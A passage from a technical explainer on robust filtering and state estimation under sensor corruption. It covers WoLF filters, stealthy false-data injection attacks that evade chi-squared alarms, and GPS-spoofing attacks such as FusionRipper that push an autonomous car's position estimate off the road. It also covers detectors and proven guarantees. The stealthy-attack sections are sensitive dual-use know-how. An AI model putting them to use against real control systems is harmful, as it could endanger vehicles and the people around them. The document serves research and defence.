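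They give the most detail for a dataset with 8,192 examples. On it, the extended Kalman filter took about as long as WoLF with the smooth weight but had three times the error. The two variational filters matched WoLF's error but took 6 and 12 times as long. Online gradient descent, the usual way to train a network on a stream of data, was 40% faster than WoLF but had twice the error. The researchers then kept the settings tuned for 10% corruption and varied the corruption from 0 to 45%. The errors of WoLF and the other robust filters rose at about the same rate, and more slowly than those of the extended filter and gradient descent.

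In a smaller regression test, every method did worse at the start of the input range, where it had processed too few examples to tell good targets from bad ones. The same problem can affect a controller that starts with a poor estimate.

The third test used Lorenz96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, with 100 state variables and a sensor for each. At every step, each sensor had a 0.1% chance of reporting a value of 100, so about one step in ten had at least one bad value. Duran-Martin and colleagues ran ensemble filters with 1,000 sample states for 1,000 steps. They applied a hard threshold to each sensor separately, so the filter could reject one bad reading and still use the other 99.

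At its best setting, a Huber-type ensemble filter did almost exactly as well as the WoLF version that averages over the samples to set its weights. But it was more sensitive to the choice of threshold c, because it clips an outlier at c and still uses it, while WoLF discards it. The result was the same with only 20 sample states and a standard correction for small ensembles.

The corruption in all three tests was random rather than chosen to mislead the filter, and no controller acted on the estimates, so the tests do not show how much WoLF would improve a policy's actions.

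### Choosing c

Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned c, and the settings of the competing filters, on the first trial of each experiment. A search routine tried different values and kept those with the lowest error. The tracking and weather tests used the error in the state, which is known in a simulation but usually not in a real system. The regression test used the median prediction error, which requires only the readings, so an engineer could use it to tune a filter on recorded sensor data.

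Another way to choose c is by rule of thumb. In one experiment in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, Duran-Martin (2025) set c to four times the noise scale and described this as a tolerance of four standard deviations. That description is a little loose, because the weight falls gradually as readings get further from the prediction. A reading four standard deviations away still gets half the squared weight of a perfect match.

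The table below shows the calculated effect of c in the random walk, using the inverse multi-quadratic weight and starting from the settled filter. The third column gives the increase in error variance for one update on clean data. The last column gives the number of readings the filter needs to come within 1 unit of the true position after a real jump to 20, with a perfect sensor.

| c | Largest possible shift | Extra error on clean data | Shift from one reading of 20 | Readings needed after a real jump |
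|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 31% | 0.2 | 19 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.7 | 11 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1% | 2.4 | 7 |
| Standard filter | Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Setting c = 4 seems a reasonable compromise here. The filter loses much less accuracy on clean data than it does with c = 2, and one bad reading can still move the estimate by at most 1.4 units, about the size of an ordinary sensor error. With c = 8, the filter follows a real jump almost as fast as the standard filter.

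### The limits that its designers state

Duran-Martin and colleagues list four limitations:

- WoLF is not robust to outliers in the dynamics.
- It assumes that the sensor noise covariance R is known.
- It assumes that the process noise covariance Q is known.
- It assumes that the distribution of the state has a single peak.

The first explains the slow responses in the last column of the table. Liu makes the same criticism: when the state changes in a way the model leaves out, down-weighting also delays convergence to the new state. The reported variance gives little warning of this. With c = 2, after three readings of 20 following the jump, the estimate is still 19.1 units off, while the filter's reported standard deviation is 2.0.

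An error in R affects the gain and, in the Mahalanobis and threshold versions, the scale the filter uses to judge a residual. If the real sensor is noisier than R implies, WoLF down-weights ordinary readings. An error in Q affects how fast the prediction's uncertainty grows between readings, and so how fast the filter recovers after down-weighting readings.

Because its posterior has a single peak, WoLF cannot represent a large residual as possibly either a corrupted reading or a real change in the state, as Fisch and colleagues' set of parallel filters can. After a sudden large change in the state, WoLF's estimate stays near the prediction.

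### Adding a test for real changes

Duran-Martin's thesis takes up the problem of real changes. It applies WoLF to the random-walk model to compute a moving average of returns on the Dow Jones share index from 2019 to 2024. An ordinary moving average, with a gain fixed at 0.095, shifts noticeably at each of the few erroneous points in the data. WoLF's gain stays close to 0.095 in normal periods and drops at the errors, so its average hardly moves.

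A second experiment combined WoLF with changepoint detection. The combined method tracks many possible times for the last change, weights each by how well it predicts the data, and starts afresh when a recent change becomes the best explanation. The simulated data had heavy-tailed noise and regression coefficients that changed abruptly with 1% probability at each step. With the standard Gaussian update, outliers repeatedly triggered false detections, and the method kept discarding what it had learned. A filter that assumed no changes did well until the first one, after about 100 steps, and then deteriorated. WoLF with changepoint detection had the lowest error over 30 runs. Its error rose after each change, as the others' did, but soon fell again.

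These results are encouraging, but WoLF's guarantee does not automatically extend to the combination. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related model, the infinite hidden Markov model, which keeps a set of regimes, each with its own parameters. At each step, the model infers whether the system has stayed in its current regime, returned to an old one or entered a new one.

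Yiu and colleagues show that if such a model uses WoLF only to update the parameters, one outlier can still have unlimited influence on the choice of regime. Every existing regime gives an extreme reading a very low probability. A new regime has vague parameters, so its predictions are spread more widely and it gives the reading a higher probability. The larger the outlier, the more strongly the model favours moving to a new regime that should not exist, even though WoLF protects the parameters of each regime.

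Yiu and colleagues address this by letting the model change regime only at the start of each batch of B readings, and by scoring each option on the weighted evidence from the whole batch. They prove that this bounds an outlier's influence on both the parameters and the regime. The choice of regime depends on squared residuals, so the proof needs a stricter condition than the original theorem, namely that W² times the square of the reading stays bounded. The inverse multi-quadratic weight also meets this condition.

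The test used 2,500 simulated readings from a system with 100 parameters and three regimes, with 1% of the readings replaced by random values between −600 and 600. The table gives averages over 100 runs. "Correct detections" is the share of detected changes that were real, and "changes found" is the share of real changes that the method detected.

| Method | Prediction error | Correct detections | Changes found | Delay in steps |
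|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 101.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.2 |
| WoLF only | 103.8 | 53% | 34% | 0.0 |
| WoLF and batches | 46.1 | 96% | 99.6% | 3.4 |

WoLF alone was no better than no protection, and both created more than 30 spurious regimes. Adding batches more than halved the prediction error. An offline method that used the whole series reached an error of 2.9, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

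On hourly electricity demand, the error was 0.57 for the unprotected model, 0.63 for WoLF alone and 0.47 for WoLF with batching. On share-trading data, the regimes changed too quickly for batches to help, so tuning gave a batch size of 1, which is equivalent to WoLF alone. The three methods' errors on this data differed by about 1%.

Yiu and colleagues have to choose B in advance, and they have no formula for how it trades robustness against delay. They also note that nobody has yet worked out how bounding influence translates into better predictions. With a larger B, a controller's policy acts on the old regime for longer after a real change. The average delay in the simulation was 3.4 steps, which would be about 0.07 seconds at 50 readings a second.

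## How can an attacker mislead a filter without setting off its alarm?

An attacker who knows the filter can work out its next prediction and choose a false reading close enough to it to seem plausible. A faulty sensor does not adjust its readings this way, so most faults produce large residuals, the differences between readings and predictions. Each false reading moves the estimate a little, which moves the next prediction, so the next false reading can be a little further from the true value. The resulting error depends on how the alarm uses the residuals and on whether the system's dynamics shrink or amplify errors in the estimate.

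### The chi-squared alarm

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes the chi-squared alarm as the dominant choice in research on this problem. The alarm computes d², the same squared and scaled residual that a gate uses, and alerts an operator or another program when d² exceeds a threshold α. If the noise is Gaussian and nobody interferes, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor, so the engineer can choose α to give any desired false-alarm rate.

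In the random walk, the residual has a standard deviation of 2, so α = 9 puts the limit at three standard deviations, or 6 units. About one clean reading in 370 exceeds it, which at 50 readings a second means a false alarm about every seven seconds. To have only one a day, an operator would have to widen the limit to about 5.2 standard deviations, which would also let an attacker alter readings by larger amounts without setting off the alarm.

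Hashemi and colleagues distinguish two ways of staying unnoticed. A zero-alarm attack keeps every d² at or below α, though an attentive operator might notice that the false alarms have stopped. A hidden attack sets off the alarm exactly as often as it would go off by chance. Since the alarm does not record how far a reading exceeds the limit, the rare readings that set it off can be of any size. The possible damage has no upper limit if the filter still uses those readings, but the attacker gains nothing from them if a gate discards them.

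Both definitions assume an attacker who knows the model, the filter, the control inputs and the alarm, and who can read and change every sensor at every step. Hashemi and colleagues compare planning for this attacker to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake, because a system that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones.

### The random walk under attack

An attacker can mislead the filter by keeping every residual just inside the limit of 6. At a gain of 0.5, the estimate then moves by almost 3 units per step, always in the same direction. After ten steps it is about 30 units off, and the alarm has not been triggered. The outlier of 100 in the earlier example moved the estimate further in a single step, but good readings then pulled it back, whereas here every reading is false. The false readings also carry no information about the true position, so the random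 part of the error grows as if there were no sensor, while the filter's reported variance stays at 1.

If a controller moves the point back by the estimate at every step, the estimate keeps returning to 0 and the loop appears to work perfectly, but the real point moves 3 units per step in the opposite direction.

To see the effect of the dynamics, let the state be multiplied by F at each step, and keep the gain at 0.5 and the limit at 6 for comparison. Apart from random noise, the error e in the estimate then follows

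- eₜ = F eₜ₋₁ + 3

| Steps under attack | Error, F = 0.9 | Error, F = 1 | Error, F = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5 | 30 | 48 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 60 | 172 |
| 50 | 29.8 | 150 | 3,492 |

With F = 0.9, a tenth of the existing error disappears at each step. The error levels off at 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, where this loss equals the 3 that the attacker adds per step. With F = 1, the error grows by the same amount at every step without limit. With F = 1.1, the existing error also grows by a tenth at each step, so the total rises exponentially.

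A tighter alarm therefore limits the error when F = 0.9 but only slows its growth when F = 1.1. If the attacker could shift the residual by only 0.2 units, the error for F = 0.9 would never exceed 1. For F = 1.1, it would still pass 30, but after 37 steps instead of eight.

Robust filters slow the drift but don't stop it. With a steady residual of 6 in the random walk, the Huber-type filter with b = 1.14 moves its estimate by 1.14 units per step. WoLF with c = 2 moves its estimate by 1.2 units per step once its variance has settled.

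### Why unstable modes matter

A system with several state variables has modes, which are patterns in the state that the dynamics multiply by a fixed factor, called the eigenvalue, at each step. A mode is unstable if its eigenvalue has a magnitude greater than 1, as with F = 1.1.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied a linear system with a Kalman filter, an LQG controller and a failure detector, in which the attacker controls some of the sensors. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for an attack to make the estimation error grow without limit while its effect on the residuals stays bounded. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, restate the condition, which has three parts:

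1. The system has an unstable mode.
2. False readings can push the filter's error into that mode.
3. The compromised sensors can produce the pattern of readings that hides the mode.

The third part always holds if the attacker can alter every sensor. Otherwise, the designer can keep it from holding by protecting a sensor that responds to the unstable mode, because that sensor's residuals will grow with the error.

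Hashemi and colleagues note that when an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the error may or may not grow without limit, depending on the structure of the system. It does in the random walk. A vehicle model with position and velocity has the eigenvalue 1 twice. An attacker who controls its position sensor can do more damage than in the random walk because the attack also corrupts the velocity estimate, so the position error can grow with the square of time.

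In a linear system, the controller does not affect whether an attacker can mislead the filter undetected. Miao and colleagues prove that adding a known signal to the control input, such as a random test signal, does not make these attacks easier to detect. The filter's prediction includes the signal, as it does any other control input, so the signal cancels out of the residual. They also point out that an attacker who knows the model and the design of the filter and detector can compute a suitable sequence of offsets without seeing the sensor data.

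### Residuals that look completely normal

Residuals of almost 6 at every step are easy to spot by looking at more than one of them. A stricter kind of attack keeps the residuals' normal distribution. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, review an attack that replaces each genuine residual with a linear transformation of it, chosen to keep the mean at zero and the covariance unchanged. The chi-squared alarm then sounds exactly as often as before.

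Among these attacks, the one that maximises the estimation error reverses the sign of every residual, so the filter corrects its estimate by the right amount but in the wrong direction. Because genuine residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the reversed sequence is statistically identical to a genuine one, and no test based only on the residuals can detect the attack.

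The damage is smaller than in the zero-alarm attack because the errors go in random directions. In the random walk, the error variance grows by 4 per step, so a typical error after 100 steps is about 20 units, compared with 300 when the residuals are held at 6. An error of 20 units is still twice the typical error of a filter that ignores the sensor.

In *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020) call an attack "strictly stealthy" if it leaves the residuals themselves unchanged. Such an attack cannot do damage by corrupting sensors alone, because the filter's estimate depends only on its starting point, the known actions and the residuals, none of which would change. The attacker would have to corrupt the actuators as well. Sui and colleagues analyse attacks on inputs, outputs or both.

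### The price of going unnoticed

Between these extremes, an attacker can trade damage for stealth. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) gives an information-theoretic limit on how much an attack of a given stealthiness can increase the estimation error, and describes attacks that reach this limit. It covers only attacks on actuators, but a similar calculation is simple for a sensor in the random walk.

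Suppose the attacker shifts the average residual from 0 to r and leaves its ordinary noise alone. The estimate drifts by r/2 per step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and the normal residual, which measures the evidence that each reading provides, is r²/8. Halving r halves the speed of the drift but cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter. Moving the estimate by D units over n steps produces total evidence of

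- D²/(2n)

For a shift of 30 units, the evidence is 45 if the attack is spread over 10 steps, 4.5 over 100 and 0.45 over 1,000. Evidence of 4.5 typically multiplies the odds in favour of an attack by about 90, and evidence of 0.45 by only 1.6. An attacker who goes slowly can therefore leave almost no evidence in the residuals, provided that the errors do not decay. Going slowly helps much less when F = 0.9, because an average residual of 0.6 can never push the error beyond 3 units.

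### Alarms that accumulate evidence

The ordinary alarm tests each residual separately, so it misses most of this evidence. If the attacker spreads a shift of 30 units over 100 steps, the average residual is 0.6, and the chance of an alarm at each step rises only from 0.27% to 0.40%. But the average of 100 clean residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so an average of 0.6 is three standard deviations from zero.

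Chattopadhyay and Mitra describe a common extension that adds up d² over a window of recent steps. The next table gives, for each alarm, the fastest drift that a constant residual can produce in the random walk without setting off that alarm. All the alarms have the same false-alarm rate of 0.27% per test.

| Alarm based on | Largest constant residual | Drift per step |
|---|---|---|
| One residual | 6.0 | 3.0 |
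| Sum of d² over 10 steps | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Sum of d² over 100 steps | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Average residual over 100 steps | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Lengthening the window helps the chi-squared alarm less and less, and can never reduce the permitted drift below 1 unit per step. The alarm squares the residuals, so it cannot distinguish a run of residuals of +2 from an ordinary mixture of positive and negative ones. An average keeps the signs, but it reacts more slowly to a sudden attack. Residuals of 6 would take about ten steps to raise a 100-step average above 0.6, and by then the estimate would be 30 units off. It makes sense to run several alarms with different windows, raising each threshold a little to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

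A quickest-detection method updates its evidence for a change after every reading, instead of using a fixed window, and raises an alarm once that evidence is strong enough. It aims to minimise the delay at a given false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Distributed Process Tracking* (2024) applies this to a network of sensors that share their Kalman estimates, and reports better performance than the chi-squared detector.

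None of these alarms can detect reversed residuals. Detecting them requires a comparison with something the attacker has not altered in the same way. Chattopadhyay and Mitra compute separate estimates from different groups of sensors and check whether they disagree. In their simulations, this raised the probability of detection by up to 75% over an earlier method, at a low false-alarm rate, even though the earlier method could rely on some sensors known to be safe.

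### Coding the sensor readings

Miao and colleagues make it harder for the attacker to work out which false readings will look plausible. The sensors multiply their vector of readings by a secret invertible matrix before sending it, and the receiver multiplies the result by the inverse. Genuine readings come out unchanged, so the filter loses no accuracy. Anything an attacker adds in transit also gets multiplied by the inverse, which usually changes its direction.

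Suppose two sensors measure the same position, and a code rotates the pair of readings by 90 degrees before they are sent. An attacker who doesn't know about the code adds 30 to both values in transit to keep the sensors in apparent agreement. After decoding, one reading is 30 too high and the other 30 too low. The disagreement produces large residuals and sets off the ordinary alarm.

Miao and colleagues prove that if the matrix changes the direction of every pattern an unstable mode can produce in the readings, an attack designed for the uncoded system can no longer stay hidden, because its effect on the residuals grows without limit along with the error. A suitable rotation always exists when there are at least two sensor outputs. The method takes less computation than encrypting every reading and does not lengthen the messages.

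An eavesdropper could eventually estimate the matrix, so the sensors and the receiver have to change it from time to time. More fundamentally, the code only protects readings after they leave the sensor. If someone puts a heater next to a thermometer or sends false satellite signals to a navigation sensor, the sensor encodes the false value and the receiver decodes it without error.

### A detector designed for hidden biases

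A bias attack is very simple but can be hard to detect. If the attacker adds 6 to every reading in the random walk, the average residual is 6 at the first step, then 3, 1.5 and 0.75. The filter follows the false readings until its estimate is 6 units off, and then the residuals look normal again. This happens quickly in a filter that follows its readings closely.

In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) design a separate filter for detection, whose gain need not minimise the estimation error. For each possible gain, they find the bias that does a given amount of damage while changing the residuals as little as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then look for the gain that makes this worst case easiest to detect. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so they solve approximations of it.

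The best gain depends on when the detector should respond. Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman gain is optimal at the moment the bias begins, whichever sensors are under attack, but it is generally not optimal later. It is optimal at the start because it makes the ordinary residuals as small as possible.

The one-dimensional system with F = 0.9 shows why. After a bias of 6 is added to the readings, the average residual of a filter with a gain of 0.5, close to the Kalman gain of 0.47, settles at 1.1. With a gain of 0.1, it settles at 3.2, because the filter follows the false readings less closely. The lower-gain filter's residuals are noisier, but once they settle, each reading provides about six times as much evidence of the bias as it does with the higher gain. At the first step, the reading provides about a quarter less evidence with the lower gain.

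In the random walk (F = 1), changing the gain does not help once the bias has lasted a while, because the filter eventually absorbs the whole bias under any constant gain that keeps it stable. Dong and Teixeira's long-run design excludes such systems, and they recommend the version based on the effect one step after the attack begins.

In a simulated heating and cooling system with six rooms and five sensors, a constant bias on three sensors raised the Kalman filter's alarm value above the threshold briefly, after which the value stayed below it. The new detectors' values stayed above the threshold under the attacks that were hardest for them to detect. With a slowly growing bias on four sensors, the average delay before detection was 43.7 steps for the Kalman filter, 29.2 for the one-step design and 25.0 for the long-run design, all at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

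These advantages depend on an accurate model. When Dong and Teixeira perturbed the model by 15%, the long-run detector's false-alarm rate rose to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% for the Kalman filter. At 20%, the rates were 8% and 4%. A detector that is more sensitive to a constant bias is also more sensitive to model errors, which can look much like a constant bias.

### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

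A self-driving car normally uses several sensors to estimate its position, so an attacker who controls only one should have much less influence. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on the localisation filter in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The filter combines satellite positions, motion sensor readings and the output of a lidar locator, which matches laser scans of the surroundings to a map. A chi-squared gate discards outliers.

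The combination protected the car most of the time. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, even these positions could not shift the estimate by 0.9 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was below 8 centimetres.

In 14% of the recorded stretches, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. The false satellite positions had pulled the estimate so far that the gate rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It resembles the lock-out of an ordinary gate, except that the corrupted sensor keeps pulling the estimate further away.

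The effect appeared mostly when the filter's uncertainty was high and the lidar locator's confidence was low. The filter then gives more weight to the satellite position, which is the right response if that position is uncorrupted. These periods come from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching, so engineers cannot easily remove them.

Shen and colleagues built an attack called FusionRipper on this finding and tested it on six recorded drives. When the attack could last for two minutes, it shifted the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These rates use the settings that turned out best for each drive. With settings chosen on other drives, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively.

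The attacker in this study can follow the car, track its location accurately, and control the satellite position the car receives while keeping the reported uncertainty at a normal-looking level. Shen and colleagues ran the attack on recorded sensor data and in a driving simulator, but not on a real vehicle. In the simulator, the complete Apollo system steered into a barrier or a traffic sign. The car's controller worked correctly throughout, but it was correcting an error that existed only in the position estimate, so it steered the car the other way. A learned policy acting on the same estimate would have no more evidence of the error than the controller did.

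It is uncertain how far these results apply to other companies' cars, because Apollo's was the only production filter available for testing. The attack also succeeded on two general-purpose robotics filters, but those were so inaccurate that random false positions usually worked too.

### Ghost Navigator and the role of motion

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the motion-sensor readings and the take-over effect, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ghost Navigator* that acceleration and high speed make a car easier to mislead. In their noise-free simulations, the gain on satellite positions rose as the car accelerated, and the same false positions caused larger errors. Turning at a steady speed made little difference. On the real Apollo filter, the error also increased modestly with speed between 0.5 and 4.5 metres per second.

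The attack in *The Ghost Navigator* targets periods when the car is accelerating or cruising. On a recorded drive, it succeeded in 82% of attempts to take the car off the road, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and in 73.5% of attempts to reach the oncoming lane, compared with 45.5%. It took an average of 16.6 seconds to get the car off the road, down from FusionRipper's 20.2, and the times varied much less.

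The evidence that motion matters is stronger than the evidence on how much it helps an attacker. The comparison added triple the expected errors to the false positions. Shen and colleagues had reported rates of 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper with tripled errors, but their test included no delay for the attacker's reaction time. The recorded drive also contained only three periods of acceleration and three of steady cruising.

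This attacker can forge satellite positions with normal-looking noise and can monitor the car's speed and heading. The researchers tested the attack on simulated data, recorded data and a real vehicle. The vehicle drove on a closed road at up to about 4 metres per second and hit obstacles at the roadside. The researchers inserted the false positions in software rather than transmitting false satellite signals, so the vehicle test shows how the driving system responds to a false position but not how easily an outsider could create one.

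Both studies suggest checking the position against an independent source. A camera that detects lane markings could notice the car leaving its lane, for example, though it would have to allow for intended lane changes and worn markings. Shen and colleagues point out that even perfect detection of an attack would leave the car without a reliable position, so it might be unable to find the hard shoulder safely and have to stop in the middle of a motorway.

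## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses some of the readings?

If an adversary can replace every reading with any value, no filter can protect the controller, because the readings no longer carry information about the state. Every guarantee therefore assumes some limit on the adversary. Researchers have proved guarantees against adversaries who can change all the readings slightly, who can change readings without limit but only at random times, or who control only a few of the sensors. These results bound the error of the state estimate, but further assumptions are needed to bound the harm done by a policy that acts on it.

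### Small changes to every reading

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, write the filter as one large matrix L that turns the list of readings, Y, into an estimate, LY. The adversary adds a list of changes, δ. A budget ε limits the length of this list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The adversarially robust filter is the matrix L that minimises

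- E[ max ‖x − L(Y + δ)‖² ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses δ with full knowledge of the true state and the noise.

In the random walk, the most damaging attack changes the readings in proportion to the settled filter's weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), in the direction that increases the filter's existing error. With ε = 1, the changes are 0.87, 0.43, 0.22 and so on, and they shift the estimate by 0.58. Using the whole budget on the newest reading would shift the estimate by only 0.5.

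With several state variables, finding the worst δ means maximising a convex function, which is often hard. Zhang and colleagues give an exact method for this case. A singular value decomposition splits L into independent directions, each with a factor σᵢ by which L multiplies changes in that direction. Let bᵢ be the part of the existing error, x − LY, that lies in direction i. The worst attack has a component of size |bᵢ|σᵢ/(λ − σᵢ²) in each direction, where λ is the number that makes the attack use exactly its budget:

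- Σ bᵢ²σᵢ²/(λ − σᵢ²)² = ε²

When λ is greater than the largest σᵢ², the left side decreases as λ increases, so a simple numerical search finds the solution. If the existing error has no component in the most sensitive direction, there may be no solution, in which case the adversary uses the rest of its budget in that direction.

Zhang and colleagues find the robust filter by simulating random trajectories, computing the worst attack on each, and adjusting L slightly to reduce the resulting error. The average worst-case error is a convex function of L, so this procedure converges to the best L if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

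### The cost in accuracy on clean data

For any L, the attack raises the mean squared error by at least

- 2ε E‖Lᵀ(x − LY)‖ + ε² λ_min

and by at most the same expression with λ_max in place of λ_min. These are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The two bounds differ only in the term with ε², so they nearly coincide for small budgets. The proof converts the maximum over all attacks into a minimum over a single number t, in an expression that contains the inverse of tI − LᵀL. Replacing LᵀL there with its smallest or largest eigenvalue gives a formula whose minimum is easy to calculate.

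The upper bound is exact for a one-dimensional state. The next table applies it to the random walk with Gaussian noise and constant-gain filters. All errors are mean squared errors.

| Budget ε | Best gain | Error on clean data | Error under attack | Error under attack at gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 5.13 | 6.76 |

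At ε = 1, the standard filter is close to the best possible and much better than the raw reading, which has an error of 5.26 under the same attack. At ε = 3, the robust filter reduces the error under attack by about a quarter. Its gain and larger error on clean data match those of the filter tuned earlier to a noise variance of 11.9. In this example, preparing for a small attack on every reading has the same effect as overstating R.

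### Why poorly observed systems are easier to attack

The trade-off is worse when the readings reveal little about some part of the state. The observability Gramian measures how much they reveal:

- Γ = HᵀH + (HF)ᵀ(HF) + (HF²)ᵀ(HF²) + … + (HFᴺ)ᵀ(HFᴺ)

If the system starts in state x and there is no noise, xᵀΓx is the sum of the squared readings from step 0 to step N. An eigenvalue of Γ near zero means the state can change in some direction with hardly any effect on the readings.

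Suppose a vehicle's state consists of its position and velocity, and a sensor measures only its position, six times. The Gramian depends on the time between readings:

| Time between readings | Γ | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [6, 15; 15, 55] | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | [6, 1.5; 1.5, 0.55] | 0.16 |

If the vehicle starts at 0 with a velocity of 1, the readings at the longer interval are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their squares add up to 55. At the shorter interval, the readings are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.55. To make the vehicle appear stationary, an adversary has to cancel these readings, which takes a budget of √55, about 7.4, at the longer interval but only about 0.74 at the shorter one.

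Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds on the damage to a Kalman estimate. The lower bound rises as the whole Gramian shrinks, and the upper bound falls as its smallest eigenvalue grows. In their simulations of this vehicle with a budget of 0.5, the robust estimator had a much lower error under attack than the standard one when the Gramian was small, and the advantage shrank as the Gramian grew. A small neural network did no better than the linear estimators, and its true error under attack was probably higher than measured because the search for attacks on it was only approximate.

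In another simulation, the sensor drifted up and down by 1 unit every ten steps. Over ten readings, this drift has a length of about 2.2, about three times the 0.75 budget the robust filter was designed for. The robust filter still did much better than the Kalman filter, and slightly better than a mixed design that the researchers had tuned on the drifting sensor. Without drift, the Kalman filter was the most accurate.

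This robust filter is still linear, so an adversary without a budget can move its estimate any distance.

### Arbitrary changes at random time steps

Schick and Mitter gave an early guarantee for readings with errors of unlimited size. They assumed that each reading had a small probability η of being an outlier. Their method ran a bank of Kalman filters, each of which ignored a different reading, assuming it was the only outlier, and then combined the results. This works if outliers are so rare that the effect of one on the filter has nearly died out before the next arrives. The proof therefore holds only in the limit as η approaches zero, and the designer must also know the distribution of the outliers.

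Chen and colleagues removed both restrictions. In their model, the adversary controls each time step independently with probability η, for any η below one half. The adversary knows the whole trajectory and all the genuine readings, has unlimited computing power, and can coordinate the false values across time. Its only limitation is that it cannot choose which steps to corrupt.

That restriction is necessary. Suppose the random walk runs for 1,000 steps and the adversary may corrupt any 50 readings. In the last 100 steps, the adversary invents a second random walk that branches off from the real one, and replaces a randomly chosen half of those 100 readings with noisy readings of the invented walk. The data then fit both walks equally well. By the end the walks are typically about 14 units apart, so any estimate is at least 7 units from one of them. The attack also works with random time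 steps if η is one half, which is why the theorem requires η to be below one half.

Noise makes it impossible to recover the exact trajectory even when no reading is corrupted, so Chen and colleagues compare their algorithm with the oracle described earlier, which ignores every false reading. They score a trajectory by how badly it fits the genuine readings and by the size of the random steps it requires. The guarantee limits the excess risk, the average amount per step by which the algorithm's score exceeds the oracle's.

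The algorithm treats the trajectory, the noise and a label for each reading (genuine or false) as unknowns, and looks for the best-scoring combination that satisfies these constraints:

- The trajectory follows the model, with noise of a plausible size.
- The trajectory fits every reading labelled genuine, up to plausible noise.
- The share of readings labelled false is at most slightly more than η.
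- In every window of time, the readings labelled false account for little more than a fraction η of the Gramian.

Finding the exact best combination could take exponential time, so the algorithm solves an easier problem, called a sum-of-squares relaxation. It looks for averages of the unknowns and of products of up to four of them, rather than a single solution. These averages must be consistent, and the average of every square must be non-negative. This takes polynomial time, and the averages are provably good enough to use as the estimate.

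The proof relies on the readings that are both genuine and labelled genuine. If 40% of the readings are false and the algorithm labels 40% as false, at least 20% belong to this group. Both the true trajectory and the estimated one must fit these readings, so the two cannot differ much in any direction that the readings reveal. Because the corruption is random, it reduces the Gramian roughly evenly over a long enough window. The readings may still reveal little about some directions, but Chen and colleagues prove that the system's own dynamics shrink errors in those directions. The squared error therefore falls by at least half from one window to the next, apart from a term that depends on the noise.

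With *m* sensor values per step, *d* state variables and T steps, the excess risk is at most

- C η log(1/η) (m + d (σ²/τ²) log log T)

plus a term that vanishes as T grows. Here σ² is the variance of the process noise and τ² that of the sensor noise. The bound goes to zero with η, and it hardly depends on T, since log log T is only about 2.6 for a million steps. However, the constant C depends on the system and can be enormous. The window length in the proof grows with the twelfth power of ρ, the largest factor by which the system can ever amplify a disturbance. If ρ is 2, that power is already 4,096. The theorem shows how the error scales, but it gives an engineer no usable figure for a particular machine.

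The theorem also requires ρ to be finite. This holds for the random walk but not for the vehicle with position and velocity, because a small error in velocity makes the error in position grow without limit. The theorem excludes unstable systems because, above a certain rate of corruption, even the oracle's error grows without limit.

The algorithm processes a whole recording at once. For online use, Chen and colleagues rerun it at every step to find a band that contains the genuine readings with high probability. They replace readings that fall too far outside the band and pass the result to an ordinary Kalman filter, where the effect of the small remaining errors soon fades. This online version has a worse factor, log T instead of log log T. A direct implementation would also be too slow for a controller that has to act 50 times a second. With four unknowns per step, it would need a matrix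 with about 8 million rows for 1,000 steps of the random walk.

A method that needs much less computation works when the system is strictly stable, so that its state always stays near some central value. The filter uses only the most recent readings and reports the central value whenever its estimate is implausibly far from it. The method fails on the random walk because the state can move any distance from its starting point, so no fixed limit separates plausible estimates from implausible ones.

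### Arbitrary changes to a few sensors

An attacker who has taken over a sensor can usually falsify its readings at every step. The remaining sensors can then correct for it only if there are enough of them. The simplest case is three noise-free sensors, A, B and C, that measure the same quantity. If at most one is lying, any value that two sensors report must be true, because at least one of the two is honest. If two sensors can lie and they agree on the same false value, no method can recover the truth:

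| True value | Lying sensors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B and C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
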